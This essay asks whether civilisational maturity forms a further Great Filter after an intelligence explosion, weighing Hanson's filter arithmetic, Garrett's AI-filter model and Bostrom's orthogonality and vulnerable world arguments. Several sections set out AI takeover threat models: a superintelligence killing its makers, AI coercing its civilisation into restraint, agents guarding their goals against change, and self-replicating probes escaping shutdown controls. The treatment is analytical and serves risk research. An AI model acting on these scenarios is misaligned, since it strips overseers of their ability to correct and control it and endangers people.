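# After the intelligence explosion: whether civilisational maturity is a second Great Filter

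## The Great Filter and the claim of a second one

The Great Filter is the step, or series of steps, so improbable that almost no dead matter ends up as a civilisation expanding visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term in the 1990s to explain why nobody has yet seen another civilisation in a universe so old and large. Most of the debate since then has been about where the improbable steps lie. Humanity has already passed them if they were the origin of life or of complex cells, but will probably fail at them if they lie ahead.

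Artificial intelligence is now a common candidate for a Great Filter step that lies ahead. A newer suggestion is that it may not be the last such step. A civilisation might survive building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, and still fail later because it is reckless, divided or hostile to others.

The intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability, driven by AI improving AI and ending in superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could speed up research enough to drive a century of technological progress in a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in quick succession. If such progress continued, it would end in technological maturity, where a civilisation has nearly all the technological capabilities that physics allows. Civilisational maturity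 is a civilisation's ability to choose good aims, keep commitments, restrain its own members and deal fairly with others. The suggestion is that a civilisation could reach technological maturity without civilisational maturity.

### Fermi's question

Over lunch at Los Alamos National Laboratory in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi and his colleagues were discussing a recent spate of UFO sightings when he asked where everybody was. According to Williams (2026), in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*, the group then calculated that, if interstellar travel is feasible, visitors should have reached Earth several times by now.

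Strictly speaking, the Fermi paradox is a question rather than a paradox. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford 2026) credits David Viewing with making the paradox explicit in 1975. Planets are common, the same physics and chemistry apply everywhere, life appeared early on Earth, and the universe is large and old, so we should expect life to be common. Technology took about 4 billion years to appear here, so it might be much rarer than life. But the Galaxy's rocky planets are on average about 7 billion years old, while Earth is 4.5 billion years old. If evolution elsewhere runs at roughly the same pace, a typical technological species has a head start of about 2.5 billion years on us.

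How silent the sky is remains open to dispute because, as Crawford grants, astronomers are far from having searched everywhere they should for signals and artefacts. But they could hardly have missed the colonisation of Earth. If anyone had taken over the planet for their own purposes, its evolutionary history would not be intact and we would not be here.

Radio silence is easier to explain than the absence of colonists. The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations now exist in the Galaxy. Crawford sets every factor except their lifetime to its most generous value, which means one technological civilisation appears each year. If each lasts 1,000 years, only about 1,000 exist at any moment, and the nearest is probably several thousand light years away, so radio silence would not be surprising. But about 10¹⁰ civilisations would have existed over the history of the Galaxy, and none of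 them colonised Earth.

### Hanson's argument

Hanson (1998) reasoned from the absence of colonists rather than the absence of signals in *The Great Filter*. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and a few individuals can start the spread even if the rest of their species has no interest. Hanson expected the same of our descendants once travel to the stars becomes possible, at least while their society stays competitive enough for people with unusual views to act on them. He gave them a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching an "explosive" point within a million years. They would then expand outward at close to the speed of light and use most of the matter and energy they could economically reach.

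Expansion on that scale would be visible. Solar collectors made from a star's asteroids would change the star's spectrum, and we would know if someone had taken Jupiter apart. Instead, astronomers have had great success explaining planets, stars and galaxies as dead matter following simple physical processes.

Hanson's best guess at the path from dead matter to visible expansion had nine steps. With some of the explanation that Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, add to them, they are:

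1. The right star system, with a stable star and a suitable planet.
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA.
3. Simple single-celled life.
4. Complex single-celled life, whose cells have a nucleus and other internal structures.
5. Sexual reproduction, which increases genetic diversity.
6. Multicellular life.
7. Tool-using animals with big brains.
8. Where humanity is now, a technological society.
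9. A colonisation explosion.

Hanson did not present the list as complete. He argued that at least one step must be much harder than it looks, because nothing among the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have got through every step. Biologists have plausible accounts of how each early step could happen without extraordinary luck, and technological optimists have a plausible account of how the last step could, but at least one of these accounts must be wrong.

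Oddly, it would be bad news if life evolved easily. Independently evolved life on Mars would show that the early steps are not the hard ones, which would leave more of the difficulty for the steps ahead. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2008 that a completely sterile Mars would lift his spirit (recounted in Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, *The Great Filter*, 2026).

We cannot easily tell from the fossil record which steps were hard. Hanson gives the example of someone who has one hour to pick five locks, which take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. They will nearly always fail, but when they succeed, the last three locks take about 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. Anyone who hears only from the successful would think the hundred-hour lock about as easy as the one-hour lock. We are in the same position, because we could only be asking the question on a planet where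 every step succeeded. Hanson thought the record fitted hard steps of around 0.3 billion years each, but on this model the time a hard step took is no guide to how long it would usually take.

Some researchers doubt that there were any hard steps. Prokopenko and colleagues describe a reassessment by Mills and others in which no step was improbable in itself, and humans arose when they did because the environment became habitable in stages. Prokopenko and colleagues disagree, and locate the difficulty in the origins of the genetic code and of symbolic language. If Mills is right, much less of the filter lies in the past than Hanson thought. Then either more of it lies in the future, or the expectation that civilisations expand visibly is flawed.

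### The filter as a product of probabilities

The fraction of planets that produce an expanding civilisation is the chance of passing the first step multiplied by the chance of passing each later step, given success at all the earlier ones. The term "Great Filter" refers to how small that product is.

Hanson's own estimate used eleven factors: roughly nine hard biological steps (a different nine from the list above), the right sort of star system, and humanity's avoidance of self-destruction. If each has a pass rate of about one in a hundred, their product is 10⁻²². Wilman and colleagues point out that the observable universe contains of the order of 10²² stars, so the expected number of expanding civilisations is about one. Humanity's future accounts for only one of the eleven factors, or two of the twenty-two orders of magnitude.

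An invented example shows where a later test would fit. Suppose there are 10²⁰ suitable planets, one for every hundred stars, and they have yielded at most one visible civilisation. The pass rates for the steps to a visible civilisation must then multiply to about 10⁻²⁰ or less. Suppose also that the steps up to a technological civilisation have a combined pass rate of 10⁻¹⁷, one civilisation in ten survives the arrival of superintelligence, and one in a hundred survivors passes a later test of maturity.

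| Stage | Pass rate | Orders of magnitude supplied | Number remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable planets | – | – | 10²⁰ |
| All steps up to a technological civilisation | 10⁻¹⁷ | 17 | 1,000 |
| Arrival of superintelligence | 10⁻¹ | 1 | 100 |
| Later test of maturity | 10⁻² | 2 | 1 |

A civilisation that has just survived its intelligence explosion has a 99% chance of failing the later test, compared with the 90% chance of failure it has just escaped. But the later test accounts for only two of the twenty orders of magnitude needed to explain the silent sky. Without it, the calculation would give a hundred visible civilisations instead of one. It can make that difference only because the earlier steps have already reduced 10²⁰ planets to a thousand civilisations.

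The easier the early steps are, the stricter the later test must be. If one planet in 100,000 produced a technological civilisation, and one in ten of those survived superintelligence, the later test could let through only one in 10¹⁴. If 10¹⁰ technological civilisations have arisen in the Milky Way, as in Crawford's generous version of the Drake equation, pass rates of one in ten and one in a hundred would still leave ten million free to expand. Hanson made the same point about disasters in general. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids nuclear war or ecological collapse, and even that would leave most of the filter unexplained.

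The total of twenty or twenty-two orders of magnitude is itself uncertain, because it assumes that expansion could have reached us from almost anywhere in the visible universe. Hanson noted that the slower the maximum speed of travel, the smaller the filter that needs explaining. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, offers a way to put a number on this. In Kipping's model, "infections" start at random in galaxies across the universe and spread at a constant speed. The word covers anything that spreads by itself and leaves no observers like us behind it, including von Neumann probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. The fraction of galaxies that remain untouched is

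e^(−X)

where X is the expected number of infections that would have reached a typical galaxy by now, counting any that began there. When X is about 7, fewer than one galaxy in a thousand is still untouched.

At a tenth of the speed of light, the model passes that point if about one star in 10¹⁶ has ever started an infection. Kipping told Williams that he had expected the expansion of the universe to cut most galaxies off from one another, and was surprised that such slow probes could fill it. They can because infections start in many places, so no single one has to cross the whole universe. Speed still matters a great deal because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the speed. On Kipping's less cautious assumption about when infections could begin, filling half the universe by today in the model takes about one start per million galaxies at a tenth of light speed, and about one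 per billion near light speed.

If expansion is that slow, the filter may need to reduce the odds by only about sixteen orders of magnitude, and a test that one civilisation in a hundred passes would supply two of those. Even the figure of sixteen is less secure than it seems, because observers like us could only find themselves in an untouched region, however rare such regions were. Our being in one is therefore weak evidence that they are common.

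### Ford's claim

Adam Ford sets out the claim of a second filter in a post called "AI, Don't be a Cosmic Jerk". Ford suggests that surviving an intelligence explosion may be a middle layer of the Great Filter, and that reaching maturity as a civilisation may be a further layer. The post is on Ford's own website, so the claim has no more authority than the arguments behind it, one of which concerns whether others might audit a civilisation's past conduct. The middle layer is the more familiar idea. In *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, published in The Conversation, Michael Garrett, for example, asks whether AI could be the Great Filter.

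"Layer" is a better word than "second filter" for what Ford describes. Hanson uses "Great Filter" for one thing, the whole distance between dead matter and visible expansion, and asks how far along it we are. A second Great Filter can then only mean another very small factor in the same product of probabilities. That idea is coherent, and Wilman and colleagues allow for several filters of equal "greatness", perhaps one behind us and one ahead, but anyone who claims a second filter has to show that the additional factor is very small.

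The idea is about as old as the term. In September 1996, Hara Ra suggested on a mailing list that the filter might lie ahead, since AIs would have to be benevolent and able to contain ruthless systems or "the whole thing comes down". Hanson did not address the point about AI in his reply, *Re: The Great Filter* (1996), but said that if the filter lay ahead, humanity would have only a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of starting a wave of colonisation. Anyone who attributes the whole of the silence to a failure of maturity has to accept odds of that order for humanity too, or explain why we are different.

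Several recent proposals also place a filter late. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) puts the decisive filter before autonomous AI industry in space, not merely before superintelligence, so a civilisation could build superintelligence and still never become visible. Wilman and colleagues describe an "even later" filter, in which a civilisation that tries to grow exponentially across the galaxy overextends itself and collapses before anyone could detect it. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, treats the Great Filter as several "Filters" and adds depopulation to them. If "filter" is used this loosely, it could apply to almost any serious danger, and readers will struggle to tell whether an author is explaining why we see no other civilisations or warning about the future.

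### Strict and loose senses of "filter"

A filter in the strict sense is a barrier that stops nearly every civilisation before its expansion becomes visible, which helps explain why we see no signs of others. Used loosely, the term means a barrier that could ruin a civilisation's long-run future, whether or not it helps explain the lack of signs.

Many dangers are filters only in the loose sense, because they do not stop a civilisation from becoming visible. A disaster that strikes after a civilisation has rebuilt a thousand star systems comes too late to keep it hidden, and a cruel civilisation that goes on expanding is as easy to see as a kind one. Conversely, a civilisation that flourished at home and never left would add to the silence without being harmed.

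Some early explanations relied on this last possibility, holding that maturity itself is why we see no other civilisations. Hanson discusses two from the 1980s. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that civilisations either destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or lose their territorial and aggressive tendencies so completely that they become very unlikely to build galactic empires. Michael Papagiannis thought that only civilisations which replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive. On both accounts, the civilisations that survive are unlikely to expand to where we could see them. If maturity is instead a further layer of the filter, as Ford suggests, the civilisations that mature have passed it, so they must either be extremely rare or have some separate reason for remaining out of sight.

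Hanson objected that the scenarios proposed by Sagan, Newman and Papagiannis would have to follow from situations like ours "with a very high reliability", and that they gave no reason to expect this. Even if some crisis removed the urge to colonise, he expected the urge to return wherever people were still free to differ. The strict version of Ford's claim has to meet the same demand, because it requires immaturity to stop nearly every civilisation, and to do so early. The loose version requires only that the danger be real for a civilisation in our position.

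A civilisation could survive its intelligence explosion and still fail later in three main ways. First, a catastrophe could spread between settlements. If many settlements exist under no common authority, which Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) calls "galactic anarchy", an accident or weapon in one could destroy the rest. Second, the civilisation could survive indefinitely but fall far short of the truly great future that William MacAskill's *Better Futures* essays set as the aim (listed in Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?*). Third, humanity could live within what Bostrom's draft *AI creation and the cosmic host* calls a "cosmic host", the being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, and be rejected for behaving in ways they will not accept.

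## Whether the arrival of superintelligence can be a filter

### Garrett's model

Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that civilisations build superintelligence before they can live on more than one planet, and that nearly all of them die as a result. Garrett assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that they all develop AI early in their technical history.

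AI improves quickly because it depends mostly on computation and data, while space travel advances more slowly because it has to contend with energy, materials and a hostile environment. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet may take many decades or even centuries. Until such a settlement exists, a single disaster can reach everyone. A civilisation with several planets could lose one and learn from the loss, or test dangerous AI somewhere remote.

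The disaster could come before or after superintelligence. Before that point, rival groups might give AI control of weapons and defence decisions, and the AI could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroyed the machines along with their makers. Later, a superintelligence might have no use for makers who take up energy and space, and could kill them with an engineered virus.

If the disaster has to come before settlement of other planets, Garrett reasons, a civilisation emits radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. That lifetime goes into the Drake equation:

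N = R* · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L

N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy emitting radio signals at any one time. The other terms fall into three groups.

| Terms | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R* · f_p · n_e | Planets suitable for life that form each year | 0.1 | Relatively well established, according to Garrett |
| f_l · f_i · f_c | Fraction of those planets that go on to produce life, intelligence and a technical civilisation | 0.1 | Optimistic assumption |
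| L | Years for which a civilisation emits radio signals | 100–200 | Assumption, from the AI scenario |

The product is 0.01 × L, so N is 1 or 2 civilisations at a time. With so few, radio searches have unsurprisingly found nothing.

Only the first value has much support from astronomy. Garrett notes that biologists suggest figures many orders of magnitude lower for the second. If that second value were one in a billion, N would be about one in ten thousand even if civilisations lasted a million years, and AI would not be needed to explain the radio silence. The lifetime is also an input, so although short lifetimes would fit the silence, the equation is no evidence that lifetimes are short.

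The result is also very sensitive to exceptions. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand survives and then lasts a billion years. The average lifetime would then be about a million years, and N would be about 10,000. Garrett's mechanism therefore has to end nearly every civilisation, not just most of them.

### How near an intelligence explosion is

Garrett's claim about the order of events looks right for Earth. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

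The main evidence Lifland and colleagues offer is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They infer from this that AI is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. But this is a single estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised by an overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and the forecasters warn that their own modelling may contain errors.

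Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo, a forecaster with the AI Futures Project, put the chance of such an explosion above 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

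Garrett does not expect a self-sustaining settlement on another planet even by 2040. But an intelligence explosion would presumably speed up space technology too, and Garrett grants that AI is likely to be a key tool for reaching other planets. The gap between superintelligence and settlement could then be far shorter than today's progress in space suggests. This matters because the model requires nearly every civilisation to die in that gap.

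### The visible-expansion objection

The main objection to treating AI as the Great Filter is that an AI that destroyed its makers would probably expand, and we would see it. Hanson once remarked that the disaster that might lie ahead "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". The forum post *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") develops this remark, arguing that an AI that takes over a planet for its own ends would have uses for the matter and energy of other stars, much as its makers would have had. The takeover would be a catastrophe for the makers, but dead matter would still have given rise to something that expands visibly through space.

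Garrett writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space exploration and could spread throughout the Galaxy despite long travel times. He takes the absence of civilisations spanning many stars as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries, but that absence can support his filter only if the machines die too.

His optimistic values imply one new technical civilisation every hundred years, or about 100 million over 10 billion years. If AI killed its makers every time, and only one in a million of those AIs expanded, about a hundred would have set out across the Galaxy. As with Crawford's figures, the number of civilisations broadcasting at any one time is a poor guide to how many could have reached us.

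The same point applies to the invented example in the previous section, where a thousand civilisations built superintelligence and a hundred survived. If the AIs that replaced the other nine hundred expanded, there would still be a thousand expanding civilisations, and the arrival of superintelligence would not have contributed to the filter.

*UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* also argues that the more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less they should believe that expanding AI is the main danger, because many civilisations like ours would then have come and gone without leaving such AIs behind. Anyone confident that civilisations usually end in takeover by expanding AI should instead think that most of the filter is behind us. This doesn't mean AI is safe, since intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and nine in ten of the few civilisations that arose might still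 lose control of their AI.

Commenters on the post tried to answer the objection by supposing that AI expands at almost the speed of light. At 99.9% of light speed, a wave crossing the Galaxy's 100,000 light years would arrive only about a century after the light from its departure, so hardly any civilisations would see it before it reached them. One possible explanation for why it has not reached us is that only people on planets it has not reached are around to ask. Another commenter objected that, in such a universe, most civilisations with empty skies would arise much earlier in cosmic history than ours, before the available planets had been taken. Regardless of that objection, expansion this fast would not make AI a filter, because the sky would look the same to us whether or not other civilisations had survived their AI.

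### AI that destroys itself

AI can be the filter only if something stops its growth after it becomes able to kill its makers but before it becomes visible from other stars. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* gives this as a reason for doubt, since there is no obvious reason for the AI to stop growing in that range.

A superintelligence might never expand because it destroys itself. Craig Walton, an earth scientist, finds it contrived to suppose that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers and then never expand. In *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, he thinks it more reasonable that whatever kills the makers also destroys the machines, or that humanity is the first civilisation in the Galaxy to get this far. The nuclear war in Garrett's scenario would destroy both makers and machines. So might a war among several AIs, which a commenter on *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*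 suggests.

The machines might also be unable to carry on without their makers. *nesiacel's shortform* raises the possibility that an AI based on a language model kills humans by accident and is then unable, or not inclined, to do much else. Dougan, who expects civilisations to dwindle through depopulation, thinks machines will remain tools and stop operating once their makers are extinct. Dougan also treats the Fermi paradox as evidence that machines do not become conscious, since conscious machines would have colonised the universe. But a machine may not need to be conscious to mine an asteroid and build a copy of itself.

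Several of these are failures of AI that falls short of superintelligence, such as an AI that cannot keep its own power supply running. If such systems usually end civilisations, the filter acts before superintelligence arrives.

Walton argues that the risk of losing everyone, human and machine, peaks while they all share one highly connected planet. Once any of them can live elsewhere, distance makes it harder for a weapon or a fault to reach them all. For superintelligence to be a filter, almost every civilisation must also destroy itself before then. On Garrett's figures there have been 100 million civilisations, with different biology, politics and machines. Half of them, or even nine in ten, might plausibly destroy themselves this way, but these accounts give no reason why nearly all should do so in the same short interval.

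### AI with no wish to expand

Sergey Popov proposed in May 2026 that AI might make civilisations lose interest in the Galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, summarises the proposal. As a civilisation grows too complex for its members to steer, they delegate more of its strategic decisions to AI. If the motives for galactic expansion were mainly prestige and romance, a rational AI would abandon expansion, without anyone having to die. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, Martin Rees and Mario Livio similarly suggested that machine successors need not be aggressive or expansionist, because natural selection will not have shaped them.

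Walton replies that natural selection is hard to avoid on a galactic scale. Copies of an AI around different stars could not stay identical, because messages between them would take years and each would have to adapt to local materials and energy. The variants that spread most would become the most common. However, this applies only to an AI that has already begun to spread. Walton accepts that an AI determined to avoid evolution would have to stay at home. Any AI that cares about preserving its present goals therefore has a reason not to spread.

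Ivliev has a different reply, which is that even an AI with no interest in empire should want backups. The condition for making them is

pV > c

where V is the value a civilisation places on its own survival and on preserving its knowledge and biological heritage, p is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe in one place would destroy it if it had no backup, and c is the cost of the backups as a share of its energy budget. Strictly, V and c need a common unit before anyone can compare them, but the reasoning is that of insurance. Backups are worth having if the expected loss without them is greater than the premium.

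The energy needed to send probes to nearby systems looks small. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10¹³ joules. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts humanity's present power use at 20 trillion watts, so one probe would take just over two seconds' worth. Ivliev counts about 10,000 target systems within 100 light years, and sending a probe to each would take about six hours' worth. These figures leave out losses at launch and the energy needed to slow down. But even a thousand times more energy would be less than humanity now uses in a year, and it would be spread over 10,000 years.

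Besides using energy, a probe that can repair itself and build others might become a rival, and an AI might fear that more than the loss of its only home. Ivliev would limit replication, audit the probes and keep the power to shut them down, but a cautious AI could reasonably doubt that such controls would hold for millions of years. So Ivliev has not shown that staying at home is irrational, but does not need to, because Popov's explanation fails if even a few old civilisations decided that backups were worth the risk.

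*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* argues that universal restraint is more plausible if AI enforces it. Its premise is that large-scale space industry needs so much computation that a civilisation will build general AI first. People would be unlikely to agree to stay small and keep to that agreement indefinitely, but a powerful enough AI could force them to. It might do so because it regards open-ended expansion as dangerous, immoral or likely to corrupt its values. The post calls this a "large-footprint filter" and considers coercion a more likely mechanism than extinction or persuasion.

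This does answer one of Hanson's worries, that a few dissenters would be enough to start an expansion, because only the AI's preference now matters within each civilisation. But AIs built by unrelated species would still have to arrive at the same preference, and the post offers motives that some of them might have without showing that nearly all would. It also sets aside the possibility that humanity is first, on the ground that current arguments are too weak to make it the default. If humanity is first, we can't infer anything from the sky about what AI usually does.

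### AI that expands quietly

An AI could also spread unnoticed. Ivliev expects successful expansion to rely on small probes that hibernate for long periods, communicate rarely, produce little waste heat and leave living worlds alone. Some might carry genomes or embryos. Surveys of waste heat from other galaxies have found no obvious case of a civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight, but they would not detect probes like these.

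We might not notice self-replicating probes even if they were in our own solar system. Ellery argues that traces of their asteroid mining would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes, and suggests looking instead for unusual isotope ratios on the Moon, where probes might have built nuclear reactors.

An AI that expanded quietly could escape our notice, but it would still have survived and spread, so no filter would have stopped it. And for the Galaxy to look empty, every expanding civilisation would have to be quiet. Ivliev does not use quiet expansion to explain the silence. At 1% of light speed, probes could cross the Galactic disk in about 10 million years, roughly a thousandth of the Galaxy's age. If even one old civilisation in our region had established self-sustaining industry in space, Ivliev would expect some trace of it here by now. Ivliev concludes that probably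 none did, so the difficulty comes before that stage.

The quieter the probes are, the weaker the evidence from our failure to find one, and Ivliev acknowledges that searches for artefacts remain underdeveloped. The absence of loud expansion is much better evidence, and suggests that few or no AIs within reach of us have gone on to use the resources of whole galaxies, regardless of what happened to their makers.

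### What counts as surviving

"Surviving superintelligence" could mean that humans are still in charge, that they are alive but without power, or that only their AI successors survive. These outcomes are very different for humans, but each leaves a civilisation that could fail later.

| Outcome | Could expansion follow? | Who faces a later test |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alive and in charge | Yes | Humans, with the AI they direct |
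| Humans alive without power | Yes, if the AI chooses it | The AI, with humans sharing the consequences |
| Only AI successors left | Yes, if they choose it | The AI successors |
| Neither humans nor AI left | No | Nobody |

The claim that humanity must still mature after its intelligence explosion fits the first outcome best. Humans could still choose their aims and correct their mistakes, so their wisdom would matter. But control is a matter of degree. If people approve whatever their AI recommends because they can no longer follow its reasoning, they are close to the second outcome even if nobody has taken control from them.

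A takeover need not kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the proportion who would die as a separate and very speculative question, and argues that expecting 25% of people to die rather than 90% should probably not change what people do very much. Humans would lose power either way. Passing a later test would then depend on the AI's judgement, and humans could suffer from a failure they could not prevent. If the AI also kept its footprint small, as in the coercive regime described above, there would be few distant settlements to attack one another, but life at home could still go badly.

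If only AI successors remained, they would face any later test instead of humanity, because they could still mismanage a dangerous technology, fight among themselves or antagonise an older civilisation. A merger of people with machines might blur the boundary between this outcome and the others, although Garrett doubts that an AI would see any long-term advantage in merging with slow and fragile biological partners.

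The definition of civilisational maturity does not require a civilisation to be biological. An AI that had killed its makers would have a terrible record of treating others fairly, but it might still be cautious, united and good at keeping its commitments.

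## Technological capability and civilisational maturity

A mature civilisation has at least four abilities: it can find out what is worth wanting, keep its commitments, restrain its own members, and deal fairly with outsiders. Technology can help with each, but it also creates new ways to fail.

### Four abilities

AI could help people work out what is worth wanting by checking claims and arguments far more patiently than human experts can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an experiment in which brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted a couple of months. But technology could also stop people from questioning what they believe. The paper describes a hypothetical religious believer who uses advances in neuroscience to make their own beliefs, and perhaps their children's, much harder to change. The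 family would then be less likely to find out if those beliefs were wrong.

Commitments are easier to keep, and to trust, when others can verify them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, suggests that an artificial agent could make keeping its earlier promises a final goal, one it pursues for its own sake, and let others check that it has this goal. Two countries might similarly bind their automated militaries to a treaty. However, the same technology would enforce bad commitments just as well, such as a treaty both sides had come to regret.

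It might also arrive after the best moment for a deal has passed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that, before anyone knows who will win a race to superintelligence, the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that reason to share.

Restraining members means stopping the few who would do great harm. AI that can search vast amounts of data might identify a bioterrorist before an attack, but a government could use the same system to identify its critics. Meanwhile, cheaper gene synthesis would reduce the expertise needed to make a bioweapon, so better policing might only keep up with the danger.

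Wealth makes it easier to deal fairly with outsiders, since a country whose share is already enormous has less to gain from seizing more. AI delegates could also help by negotiating with full knowledge of each side's secrets, reporting only the agreed deal and forgetting everything else. But a wealthy civilisation may still choose to treat outsiders unfairly. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls the harm that European inventions for crossing oceans and fighting overseas did to the indigenous populations of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. In future the outsiders might be AIs. Their owners would profit from making them as productive as possible, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares their possible treatment to that of factory-farmed chickens.

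### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the most general reason to think that a civilisation could become more capable without becoming more mature. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out the means to an end. An AI could be superhumanly good at all of these and care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis has minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system might be unable to hold a complex goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

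The thesis draws some support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. But the thesis does not depend on this view. Even if some beliefs motivate action by themselves, an agent might have desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs.

We also cannot count on an intelligent agent to correct a bad goal. An agent is less likely to achieve its present goals if it stops having them, so it usually has a reason to protect them from change. A more intelligent agent would presumably be better at protecting them. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to become motivated by compassion.

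However, the thesis is only about which combinations are possible. It refutes the argument that any civilisation clever enough to cross the Galaxy must also be good, but it does not show how likely such a civilisation is to have terrible goals. Bostrom thinks AI could be far less like us in its motives than an alien species would be, because the aliens would at least have evolved. Members of an intelligent social species might resent free-riders and care about their reputations, which would help them keep commitments and restrain one another. They might also be loyal to their own group, which is less promising for outsiders.

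### Inventions that require strong governance

A civilisation could have good aims on the whole and still be unable to control a few of its members. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not invented one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care, and we have no way to uninvent a technology.

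Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. Even if the American government had banned nuclear physics, scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. Eventually extortionists, nihilists and people curious to see what would happen would have started destroying cities.

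The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It states that continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives that condition three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone strongly opposes.
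2. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where countries see their vital security interests at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

When a weapon is easy to make, good behaviour by nearly everyone is not enough to prevent its use. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10 billion people and one in a billion tries to use such a weapon each year. If the police stop 99% of these ten yearly attempts, one will still succeed every ten years on average.

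Bostrom considers it an open question whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The devastation it describes is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. A civilisation could recover from that, so the hypothesis could be true without any civilisation failing permanently. A vulnerability can also close if someone invents an affordable defence. A later filter would require the stronger version of the hypothesis that Bostrom also defines, which concerns extinction or the permanent blighting of a civilisation's potential.

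Using mass surveillance to prevent catastrophe has its own dangers. A commenter on the forum post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that Bostrom does not simply advocate mass surveillance, but claims it would be necessary if, say, biotechnology allowed a single malicious person to start a pandemic that killed billions. But a state able to intercept every such person could also intercept anyone who questioned its aims. Greater control over its members might therefore make a civilisation worse at working out which goals are worth pursuing.

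### A century of technology in a decade

Institutions might adapt to a dangerous invention if they had decades to do it, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that they probably won't have that long. On its model, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of progress at recent rates. Human research effort grows far too slowly for that, at about 4% a year. But in the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it first matches human effort. Slow experiments and equipment shortages would waste some of that growth, but even if they raised the requirement to 10,000-fold, the growth would far exceed it.

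The paper illustrates how this might affect decisions with a thought experiment in which the events of the last hundred years happen ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

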